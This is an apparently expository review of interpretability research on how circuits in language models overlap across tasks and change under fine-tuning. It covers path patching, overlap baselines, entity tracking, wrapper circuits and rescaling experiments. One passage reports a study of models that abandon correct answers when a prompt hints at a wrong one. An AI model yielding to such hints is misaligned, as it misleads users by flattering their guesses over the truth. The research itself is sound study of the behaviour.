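The formula assumes that every component is equally likely to enter a circuit. In practice, discovery methods pick some kinds of components far more often than others, so the true chance level can be much higher.

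### Indirect objects and coloured objects

Merullo and colleagues made the early case for reuse by comparing two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, indirect object identification (IOI) and a task about coloured objects. Each prompt in the second task starts with an example question and its answer, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

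Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching and kept the 2% most important heads at each stage. The two circuits share 25 of their 32 distinct heads, or 78%. Of the other seven, four occur only in the IOI circuit and three only in the colour circuit. By chance, two circuits of this size would share about two of the model's 384 heads. The percentage depends on the cut-off, which the researchers set at the lowest level that included the heads they had identified in both circuits. As in the original IOI study, they left the feed-forward layers out of the circuits.

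The heads also do similar work in the two tasks. Some detect that a word has occurred before, and mover heads later copy a word into the answer. The step in between differs. In IOI, inhibition heads ("S-Inhibition Heads" in the original study) use the repetition to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads use it to point the mover heads towards the right object. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance for three colours. The same intervention on randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at about 50%.

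The three inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly harmed the answer. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend equally to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

That gain is easy to overrate because the researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong when they intervened on the heads. Intervening on the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, an almost direct result of lowering the scores of two wrong answers. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative. Redirecting only these heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, mostly through their effect on the mover heads, as in IOI. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution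 to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works on colours as well as names, although the unmodified model does not use it effectively in the colour task.

Overlap is not always this high, as two other tasks show. On the "greater than" task, GPT-2 Medium's circuit has 18 components, of which three also belong to the IOI circuit and four to the colour circuit. On a task that asks for a country's capital, four of the circuit's 16 components belong to both of those circuits. Merullo and colleagues report these as shares of the new task's circuit (17%, 22% and 25%). The 78% is intersection over union, and by that measure all three figures would be 10% or less. Low overlap can still include real reuse. In the capitals circuit, seven heads write the capital into the answer, and four of them are mover heads from the other two circuits. The circuits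 differ mainly in the earlier steps, where feed-forward layers build up the information about the country.

The overlap between IOI and the colour task shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also behaved as mover or negative mover heads on the colour task, though with less effect on the answer. Comparing only the top ten heads misses this similarity. However, similar behaviour is weak evidence of reuse if the task hardly depends on the head.

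### When the wrong circuit does as much damage

Li and Subramani point out that two tasks may share components because every task needs them. They tested this on two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of a set of science questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families.

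They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, usually the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains the components that appear in at least a share *P* of those example circuits $C_i$. To check that a task's examples rely on the same components, they calculated

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. Despite its name, this measures reuse across examples of one task, not across tasks.

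They measured sharing between tasks with a specificity gap, which is the loss on a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. If each task has its own mechanism, the gap should be large. They calculated both measures for circuits made of heads and whole feed-forward layers, and again for circuits made of individual neurons within those layers. Each cell in the table gives the result for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, then the result for relevance patching, another gradient-based method.

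| Unit of the circuit | Median Reuse@50% | Average specificity gap (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole feed-forward layers | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Examples of the same task mostly use the same heads and layers, but removing another task's circuit at this level does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. A circuit made of neurons matters mainly for its own task, but it contains only a small part of what any one example uses. Mean ablation gave similar results.

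Li and Subramani also divided the components in each pair of circuits into those the circuits share and those found in only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some components were task-specific even at this coarse level.

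For their capacity-matched control, Li and Subramani ablated randomly chosen components from outside the circuit, matching the circuit's components in number and kind. By their counts, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 feed-forward layers, so none are left outside it to sample. The control then has to remove fewer feed-forward layers or components of another kind, which makes the circuit look more important than it would in a fair comparison. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it compares task circuits with one another.

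### Counting a feed-forward layer as one component

Much of the overlap at the coarse level comes from treating a whole feed-forward layer as a single node. In Gemma 2 2B, each feed-forward layer has 9,216 neurons. If two tasks each use an independently chosen random 10% of the neurons in every layer, the overlap between their neuron circuits is about 0.05. If the nodes are whole layers, both circuits contain every layer, and the overlap is 1.

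The way the circuits are selected adds to the problem. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 feed-forward layers, and a typical circuit of 10% of these components contains about 22 of the layers and two heads. Any two sets of 22 layers out of 26 share at least 18. Even if two such circuits share no heads, they have at least 18 of their 30 distinct components in common, an overlap of 60%, however unrelated the tasks. The chance level of 5% is therefore not a useful baseline. Li and Subramani report average overlaps of 83% and 88% for their two Gemma models, which look far less remarkable against a minimum of about 60%.

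This also suggests why the specificity gap is tiny in these models. Zeroing most of the feed-forward layers may leave a model unable to do anything, no matter which task's circuit the researcher removes. Relevance patching selected more heads and fewer layers in the Gemma models, and the gap there rose to 13 or 14 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gap stayed within about a point of zero. Relevance patching's circuits in those models did only slightly more damage than the random control, so they could not be very specific.

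Some of this overlap may still be reuse. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits share 17 components, of which 14 are feed-forward layers and three are attention heads. One head mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to whichever words are relevant to the task. Li and Subramani suggest that such components do general-purpose work, such as retrieving stored knowledge or turning words into a more useful form. That would count as reuse, but they did not examine what the feed-forward layers do.

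Measuring overlap in finer units, such as features, doesn't settle the question either, because the features shared across a task's examples may represent its format. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with features from sparse autoencoders. Ablating the 256 features shared by most IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own most important features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. Two tasks with the same prompt format could therefore overlap substantially without sharing any part of the solution.

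### How far a task's circuit overlaps with itself

Chance gives a lower reference point for overlap. Researchers can get an upper one by finding the same task's circuit twice, on different examples, and measuring how much the two results overlap. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* for models that grade text, for instance by rating how grammatical a sentence is or how similar two sentences are. They split each task's prompts randomly into two halves, found the 100 most important connections on each half, and measured the overlap. They repeated this with ten random splits for five models and five tasks, although some combinations are missing for one model.

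The average overlap of a task with itself ranged from 22% to 78%, against less than 7% for random sets of connections. Qwen2.5-7B reached 76% on grammaticality. Gemma-3-12B reached only 22% on restaurant and shop reviews, but using all 500 pairs of prompts instead of 145 raised this to 46.5%. A low figure can therefore result from using too few examples. It can also result from counting connections rather than components. On grammaticality, Gemma-3-27B's overlap was 34% for connections but 65% for components. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that larger models have several equivalent routes through the same components and that different examples bring out different routes.

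Overlap between tasks should be compared with this noise ceiling as well as with chance. Suppose two tasks overlap by 45% and chance is 5%. If each task overlaps with itself by 75%, the overlap between them is a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling. If each overlaps with itself by only 45%, the two tasks are as similar as the method can show. In the judging study, connections overlapped by 24–49% between different tasks, with a ceiling of 65–80% on the tasks with the most data. So the tasks shared much of their structure, but their circuits were not the same.

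The prompt's wording also affects the measured overlap. Rephrasing the instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing new examples did. Renaming the prompt's field labels too (from "Sentence" to "Input", for example) lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points. In the most extreme case, the original and reworded versions of one task overlapped by only 18%, less than two different tasks usually do. Researchers who test a general task and a target task in different formats may therefore underestimate how much the tasks share.

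### One circuit with two mechanisms

Searching for a single circuit on a mixture of tasks creates the opposite problem. Discovery methods usually score every connection on each prompt, average the scores over all prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages. A connection that scores 10 on arithmetic and 0 on the other task averages 5 over an even mixture, well above one that scores 1 on both. The search therefore keeps the main connections of each task, even if no prompt uses both sets.

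*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows how common this is. The experiments combined pairs of tasks drawn from four: arithmetic, IOI, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding (remembering which object is in which box). Across all the models, methods and proportions tested, 88–99% of the mixed circuit's connections also belonged to at least one of the two separate circuits. The mixed circuit always included connections exclusive to each task.

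A circuit found on a mixture of tasks can be faithful to each of them, so high faithfulness does not show whether the tasks were mixed. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for repeated sequences had a faithfulness of −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than ablating everything. The circuit found on both tasks together scored 0.63 on each. Even when IOI made up only 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful to IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone.

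The effect did not hold for two of nine pairs with the simpler version of edge attribution patching. In one, the circuit found on arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for arithmetic alone.

To test whether two tasks have merged in a jointly fine-tuned model, researchers need to find each task's circuit using only that task's prompts, compare the two circuits, and check whether the shared components perform the same function in both tasks. Searching for a circuit on the training mixture, though an obvious choice, could easily make the tasks appear to have merged when they have not.

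Even a single task can involve several mechanisms. The same study created variants of each task, such as an IOI sentence with a third person or a question about a different box, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did. The median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits worked and 0.55 when only one did. Overlap was lower, at 0.45, for the seven pairs where neither worked, but otherwise it gave almost no indication of whether a circuit would work on the other variant.

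### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

Overlap counts every connection equally, whereas faithfulness depends on what the connections do together. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 90 have an overlap of 90/110, or 0.82. But each fails completely on the other's task if one of the ten connections it lacks is the only one that carries that task's answer to the output. Two circuits of the same size that share only ten connections have an overlap of 0.05, yet each performs the other's task well if those ten account for nearly all of the performance on both tasks.

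*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) found a disagreement of this kind. The paper compared ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested formal language ability, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested functional ability, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Research on the human brain suggested that the formal tasks might share one network, separate from the functional ones.

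The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another, so overlap gave no sign of a common formal network. When measured by cross-task faithfulness, however, circuits for each type of task performed other tasks of the same type better than tasks of the other type. Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks may share mechanisms. A fine-tuning study that reported only overlap would have missed this grouping.

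Circuits that overlap can also have similar functions. Mondorf, Wold and Plank, in *Circuit Compositions* (2025), found that similar string-editing operations have overlapping circuits, which they could combine into circuits for more complex operations. Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind don't rule out that the shared components are ones every task needs. Testing the circuits on an unrelated task, such as subject-verb agreement, would help. If the circuit for one editing operation performs another well but fails on the unrelated task, such components are a less likely explanation for the overlap.

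Inserting activations from one task into another tests function more directly. Feldhus and colleagues asked models to judge the same texts in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a yes-or-no answer (or a similar pair of labels), and identified the components that both circuits contained. They then took those components' activations from a prompt that had produced a high rating and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt that had not produced the positive answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer switched to positive in 66–100% of cases, depending on the dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, it switched in at most about 4% of cases on the two datasets with enough examples to be informative. In Gemma-3-27B, the rate was 97% on one dataset and below 6% on the other four.

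The circuits for the two formats shared components in all these models, but the signal reliably carried over in only some of them. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to later, format-specific components that cannot use the inserted signal. The shared components might instead serve different functions in the two formats, which would produce the same results. Under either explanation, a list of shared components could not have predicted which models would reliably carry the signal over.

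### Reuse before fine-tuning

GPT-2 Medium reused its mover heads for names, colours and capitals without any fine-tuning on those tasks. Circuits in Gemma and Llama also overlapped heavily before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow many kinds of requests. Finding shared components in a jointly fine-tuned model is therefore not evidence that joint training created the sharing. If two tasks overlap by 83% both before and after joint training, the training had no visible effect on their overlap. To show that joint training had an effect, researchers have to measure a larger change than training on the target task alone produces.

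Li and Subramani tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B before and after instruction tuning, so their results allow a rough comparison of the two stages. At the level of heads and layers, with integrated gradients and zero ablation, the average specificity gap was close to zero in all four models, rising from 0.4 to 1.1 points in Gemma and from −0.6 to 0.2 in Llama. At the level of neurons, the gap was larger after tuning in both models, with either discovery method and either kind of ablation. It grew by 5.4 to 16.1 points under zero ablation and by 1.3 to 4.6 points under mean ablation.

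If anything, the tasks depended on more separate neurons after training on many kinds of requests. In Gemma, part of the increase could come from higher accuracy, because the instruction-tuned model scored about six points higher on average, so ablation could lower its accuracy by more. In Llama, average accuracy hardly changed. But the size of the increase depended heavily on the kind of ablation, and Li and Subramani did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The comparison covers only two pairs of models and includes none trained on a single task, so it cannot show whether the increase came from training on many tasks or from further training of any kind.

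## When fine-tuning strengthens the circuit already there

The simplest account of fine-tuning is that it mostly improves mechanisms the pretrained model already has. Under the amplification hypothesis, which applies this account to circuits, the same components perform a task before and after fine-tuning, and they work in the same way but with a larger effect.

If the hypothesis holds for a task, a circuit found in the base model should still perform the task in the fine-tuned model. Its components should have the same functions, and the improvement should come from their stronger or more accurate output. The hypothesis fails if the fine-tuned model can perform the task without the old components, or if most of the improvement comes from components that did not contribute to the task before fine-tuning.

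In an intermediate case, other components join the circuit and do the same job as the old ones. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports this for models fine-tuned on indirect object identification (IOI) and calls it "circuit amplification", although strictly speaking that term describes only part of the change.

### Keeping track of boxes

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which property belongs to which thing. Each prompt places seven objects in seven boxes labeled with random letters ("The apple is in Box F") and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The statements name the object before the box, but the unfinished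 sentence names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding the longest matching text earlier in the prompt and copying what comes next.

They compared Meta's Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it: Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations that users had shared; Goat-7B, trained on synthetic arithmetic problems using LoRA; and FLoat-7B, trained on the same arithmetic data without LoRA. Comparing Goat-7B with FLoat-7B shows whether the fine-tuning method makes a difference.

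Path patching in Llama-7B gave a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. A head that works at two positions in the prompt counts twice.

- Five Structure Readers act at the box's label in the original statement and gather information from that statement.
- Twenty Position Detectors act at the box's label in the question. They use this information to work out where the right object stands in the list.
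- Seven Position Transmitters carry that position to the end of the prompt.
- Forty Value Fetchers act at the end of the prompt. They use the position to attend to the right object and copy it into the answer.

The circuit therefore finds the object by its place in the list. Prakash and colleagues showed this by patching heads between prompts with different boxes and objects. Suppose the correct answer to the original prompt is the third object in its list, and the correct answer to the other prompt is the first object in a different list. If the heads patched in from the other prompt carry position, the model should answer with the first object in the original list. Five of the seven Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors carried position. All 40 Value Fetchers carried the identity of the object. The researchers could not establish what the Structure Readers do, so they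 named them after the words these heads attend to.

The same groups of heads had the same functions in all three fine-tuned models. Prakash and colleagues then ran each model with only the 72 heads in Llama's circuit intact, mean-ablating the others. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with only Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
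|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero in every model. This is a weak comparison, because a score far below 14% means the model rarely named any of the seven objects. Ablating so many heads at random probably damages much more than entity tracking.

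The arithmetic data contained no boxes or objects to track, yet training on it improved the entity-tracking circuit and raised accuracy on that task by 16 points. Vicuna's accuracy hardly changed, so further training alone does not produce the gain. It is unclear why arithmetic helps. Working with long numbers requires finding digits by their position, which might strengthen the positional signal that entity tracking uses, but the study did not test this. The study also included no model fine-tuned on entity tracking, alone or together with arithmetic, so it shows what training on a general task can do for a target task's circuit but not what joint fine-tuning would add.

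### Patching between models

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step of the circuit had improved. The method gives both models the same prompt and moves an activation from one to the other.

1. The fine-tuned model runs on a prompt, and the researcher saves the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Llama-7B runs on the same prompt, but the researcher overwrites the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones. The rest of Llama-7B computes as usual.
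3. The researcher repeats this over many prompts and compares Llama-7B's accuracy with its normal 66%.

The method works only if the base model can use the fine-tuned model's activations. Two models with the same accuracy could encode the same information in incompatible ways, and patching would then fail even if the researcher had chosen the right heads. Patching worked here, which is evidence that fine-tuning left the format of the signals largely unchanged.

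Patching the Value Fetchers from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Patching the Position Transmitters also raised its accuracy substantially.

The Value Fetcher result is more striking, but it is weaker evidence of where the improvement arose, because these heads come last in the circuit and their outputs already reflect any improvement in earlier steps. When the Position Transmitters' outputs are patched, Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers still have to find the object, and they do so more accurately. At least part of the gain must therefore come from a better positional signal.

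Prakash and colleagues patched groups of heads from the circuits they had found in Goat and FLoat, and those circuits are larger than Llama's. Patching these groups could restore the full gain even if much of it came from heads outside the 72 in Llama's circuit.

### How much of the gain the old circuit explains

A faithfulness of 0.89 sounds as if the old circuit explains nearly everything, but most of that score reflects what the model could do before fine-tuning. The amplification hypothesis is about the improvement. If *C* is the base model's circuit and *M* the full model, the share of the improvement that appears with only the old circuit intact is

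$$\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(C) - P_{\text{base}}(C)}{P_{\text{tuned}}(M) - P_{\text{base}}(M)} .$$

For Goat, this share is (73 − 66)/(82 − 66), or 44%. For FLoat, it is 38%. In both models, more than half of the gain depends on heads outside the circuit. These shares are rough because accuracies measured on 500 prompts have standard errors of about two points. The 72 heads may not account for all of the 44%, because the experiment left every feed-forward layer intact, and improvements in those layers count toward the circuit's share.

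In the extreme case, a base circuit could keep its old accuracy of 66% in a model that now scores 82%. Its faithfulness would still be 0.80, even though all of the improvement came from outside the circuit.

When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found 175 heads in each, in the same four groups. Each circuit contains 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit (75%), but the intersection over union is only 0.28. They describe the new circuits as approximately supersets of the old one and conclude that fine-tuning added components with the same functions.

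Some of this growth may come from the search for each circuit. Path patching ranks heads but does not determine how many to keep. The researchers started from 90 heads in Llama and 200 in each arithmetic model, then removed those that contributed little. A search in Llama that also started from 200 might have kept more than 72 heads. Llama's circuit was certainly incomplete, because with all its Value Fetchers ablated, the full model still answered 19% of prompts correctly, while the circuit answered none.

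Llama-7B scored 77% when only the heads in the fine-tuned Goat model's circuit were left intact, compared with 66% for the full Llama-7B model. Many of the "added" heads may therefore have been able to help before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the ablation also removed heads that worked against the right answer. If so, fine-tuning could have raised accuracy partly by weakening such heads, which a search for helpful components would miss. FLoat's circuit scored only 69% in Llama-7B, so the effect depends heavily on which heads remain.

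The study is better evidence that fine-tuning preserves the existing mechanism than that it strictly amplifies it. The fine-tuned models still find the object by its position, using most of the same heads, but they seem to use a larger circuit. Prakash and colleagues limit their claim to one task and three fine-tuned models.

### Wrappers over old abilities

Jain and colleagues studied what happens to an old ability when fine-tuning appears to remove it. They mostly used small transformers whose abilities they could specify in advance, either by compiling them from known programs or by training them on strings generated by a formal grammar.

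In their main task, a model learns in pretraining to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, and fine-tuning then trains it to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contains exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model can get the right answer by learning to count *b*, or by counting *a* as before and adding one. If *f* is the old ability, the shortcut computes

$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1 ,$$

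and the small addition *g* is the wrapper. The shortcut fails on new strings that don't follow the pattern, which makes it easy to detect.

The solution the model learned depended on its pretraining. When *b* made up only 0.1% of the letters it had practised counting, the model mostly learned the shortcut. At 10% or 30%, it learned to count *b* properly, even when most of the fine-tuning strings followed the pattern. A model that has already partly learned a useful ability is therefore more likely to build on it, as the amplification hypothesis suggests.

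After fine-tuning, the models with the shortcut could no longer count *a*, judging by their answers. Jain and colleagues pruned the neurons that most interfered with the old task. In models fine-tuned with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the count of *a* and made the count of *b* worse. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could still recover the number of *a*'s from the intermediate layers. The models were therefore still computing the count of *a*, but a few neurons were altering the result.

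They also tried reverse fine-tuning, which trains the model on its original task again. Models that had practised counting *b* often enough in pretraining recovered the ability to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with the wrapper shortcut needed about 3,000, only moderately faster than a model that had learned to count only *b*, which needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*.

A test on models that write short children's stories gave similar results. Jain and colleagues trained the models to write stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. Some of these models still wrote twists in 69% of their stories, so we can conclude little from their quick recovery. Two others had fallen to 12%, the same rate as a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, these two reached 56% and 44%, while the control reached 31%. After 300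 steps, they reached 69% and 81%, while the control reached 44%.

The results have exceptions at larger learning rates, where fine-tuning changed what some of the compiled models attended to and probes sometimes recovered less of the old ability. Jain and colleagues define fine-tuning as further training at a much lower learning rate than in pretraining, so their conclusion doesn't cover training at higher rates.

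A wrapper differs from amplification because it leaves the old circuit's work unchanged. The behaviour changes because a small new component adds a step that uses the old circuit's output. Comparing only the old circuit before and after fine-tuning would therefore show no change.

### Fine-tuning by rescaling alone

One way to test how far amplification can go is to forbid everything else. A 2026 experiment posted to an online forum did this in a language model with 67 million parameters. Earlier work had decomposed each of the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction to its output. Fine-tuning could change only a scale factor $m_i$ for each selected piece:

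$$W' = \sum_i m_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction the piece reads, $u_i$ is the direction it writes, and every $m_i$ starts at 1. Training could strengthen a piece, weaken it or reverse its sign, but it could not create a new one.

The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its English. Rescaling a single piece, in an attention layer, was enough. Training on about four German tokens reduced German predictions to chance with little damage to English, whereas LoRA needed about 32. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the decomposition and the choice of piece had already used much more German text.

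Rescaling 16 pieces, most of which responded to foreign languages in general, also damaged French, Spanish and Italian, and LoRA overtook this method as the amount of German data grew. Rescaling only the one piece labelled as specific to German left French and Spanish almost untouched, though it still damaged Italian. A LoRA update confined to the same weight matrix damaged all three, so restricting the change to an existing piece protected French and Spanish in a way that restricting only its location did not.

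The experiment shows that rescaling can be enough to remove an ability. The best solution reversed the sign of the German piece, and a solution that greatly amplified it worked less well. The author accepts that a model trained this way can't really learn anything new. A harder test of the amplification hypothesis, not included in this experiment, would apply the same restriction to a task the model does badly, such as entity tracking, and measure how much of LoRA's improvement rescaling can match.

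### Tests on newer models

Studies from 2026 have looked for existing mechanisms in newer model families. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt contradicts a fact it has memorized. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model in nine ways and repeated the main comparisons on larger Qwen models and on Llama and Phi models. The largest gains came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two given answers. On questions like those in training, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 59% to 96%, counting only answers that gave either the prompt's version or the memorized one.

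Gupta and Gupta ablated each of the model's 336 heads in turn, before and after fine-tuning. Seven or eight of the starting model's eight most important heads remained in the top eight in every fine-tuned version they tested this way. None of them were among the most important heads for a matched task that required recalling a fact from memory. Ablating the eight heads lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on the conflict task but by only 0.35 on the recall task, so these are not heads that every task needs. However, comparing only the top eight heads cannot show whether fine-tuning also brought in others.

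They also computed, before any fine-tuning, the average difference between the starting model's activations when it followed the prompt and when it followed its memory. Adding this difference to the starting model's activations recovered 35% of the gain from DPO, at a strength that passed their checks for side effects. In a model fine-tuned on examples of conflicts between prompt and memory, subtracting it reduced the rate of following the prompt to 27%, compared with 67% when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. This 40-point difference is far larger than the improvement from fine-tuning, about six points on a similar measure, so the subtraction must also have disrupted what the starting model could already do. The 35% is better evidence about the gain, but it leaves most of the gain unexplained.

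Broad training did not always help in this study. Reinforcement learning on ordinary questions about supplied passages raised the model's score on those questions by 12 points, but raised its tendency to follow a prompt that contradicted its memory by less than one point on average. These two skills look more closely related than arithmetic and entity tracking, so it is hard to predict from task descriptions which general task will strengthen which circuit.

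*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports a case where a broad task did have such an effect, though an unwelcome one. The paper studies models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B". In three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, restoring eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the hint reversed 69–92% of these changes. Restoring random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

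Pretrained models already followed such hints in plain text. In chat format, most of them rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 general assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, the resulting model gave in to hints at least as often as one fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Restoring the eight heads identified in Meta's instruction-tuned version reversed 54–73% of the answer changes. The general training had led the model to use an existing circuit in a new format.

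Later reinforcement learning also made hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons between successive versions of the open models Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. In the smaller models they tested, this moved the hint's effect 61–73% of the way to the other version's level. The heads that attend to the hinted answer lie just above these layers, and changing their attention alone had much less effect.

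The circuit's effect therefore grew largely because of changes in earlier layers. In a separate comparison, an instruction-tuned model's behaviour barely changed when the weights that control what the circuit's heads attend to and output were restored to their pretrained values. Searching only the circuit's weights for the amplification would have missed most of it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training does not build the circuit they identified, but say it may still change these heads and other parts of the model.

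### Tasks the model could already do

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that the model could partly do before fine-tuning. Llama-7B already scored 66% on entity tracking, and the Qwen model followed the prompt in more than half of the conflicts. Researchers chose such tasks partly because they have to find a circuit in the base model before they can test whether it survives fine-tuning, and a model that answers at chance may not have one. Such studies are therefore likely to leave out tasks for which fine-tuning has to build a new circuit.

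*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* raises this objection to the work on entity tracking, so it uses mathematical tasks on which the base models did poorly. Fine-tuning seemed to rewire circuits on these tasks.

Fine-tuning a model that can already do the task doesn't guarantee amplification either. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning and found large shifts even on a task where initial accuracy was above 85%. Attention components changed much more than feed-forward ones. The paper's main measure sums the changes in each connection's effect, so it would also rise if every connection became stronger. However, the paper also reports that many of the circuit's important components changed.

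## When circuits are rewired, move or form anew

Fine-tuning can rewire a circuit's existing components, move a function to other components (migration), or produce a function that no part of the base model performed (formation). Many studies compare lists of components or connections before and after training, which isn't enough to distinguish the three changes reliably. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining or single-task fine-tuning, not from joint fine-tuning.

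### Testing for each change

To show that fine-tuning rewired a circuit, researchers have to patch individual paths in both the original and the fine-tuned model. For example, if the Name Movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit now take their signal from new heads, patching the path from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers has little effect in the fine-tuned model, while patching the path from the new heads has a large effect.

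Showing that a function has migrated from one component to another takes more evidence. In the base model, the old component must perform the function and the task must depend on it. In the fine-tuned model, the task must no longer depend on the old component, and another component must perform the function instead. That other component must not have performed it in the base model; otherwise, the two shared the function from the start and only the balance between them has changed. Backup heads complicate the test because they can hide how much the task still depends on the old component.

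To show that fine-tuning formed a new circuit, researchers have to establish that the base model lacked the circuit's function. Low accuracy isn't enough evidence, because the model may compute what it needs and fail to use it, or a wrapper may alter the result, as in the letter-counting experiments. A better test scores every head in the base model on the function, for example on how strongly it copies the name it attends to. If a head already copies names but attends to the wrong ones, fine-tuning only has to redirect it. Formation is easiest to establish in pretraining, because a randomly initialized network has no such functions.

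A changed list of components is weak evidence that a circuit has been rewired, moved or formed anew. Suppose a circuit is defined as the three heads with the largest effects, and heads A, B, C and D have effects of 3, 2, 1 and 0.9. Fine-tuning raises D's effect to 1.1 and changes nothing else. D replaces C in the circuit, so the overlap (intersection over union) between the old and new lists is only 0.5, even though C does exactly what it did before and no function has moved. Conversely, a head can start to do something else but remain important, which leaves the list unchanged.

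### Arithmetic that the base model does poorly

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* examines tasks on which fine-tuning makes a large difference. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, separately on addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. The base model's accuracy ranged from 9.9% (addition and subtraction with numbers up to 500) to 46.9% (the same task with numbers up to 100). LoRA at rank 32 raised these figures to 69.7% and 97.4%.

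The researchers searched for a circuit in the base model and at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning, each time keeping the 5% of connections with the highest scores. They then calculated a change rate,

$$R = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n N} ,$$

where $d_i$ counts the components (or connections) that joined or dropped out of the circuit in the *i*-th step from one checkpoint to the next, *n* is the number of steps, and *N* is how many the base model's circuit had. The components stayed largely the same, while the rate for connections was two to three times as high. Both kinds of change became rarer as training went on.

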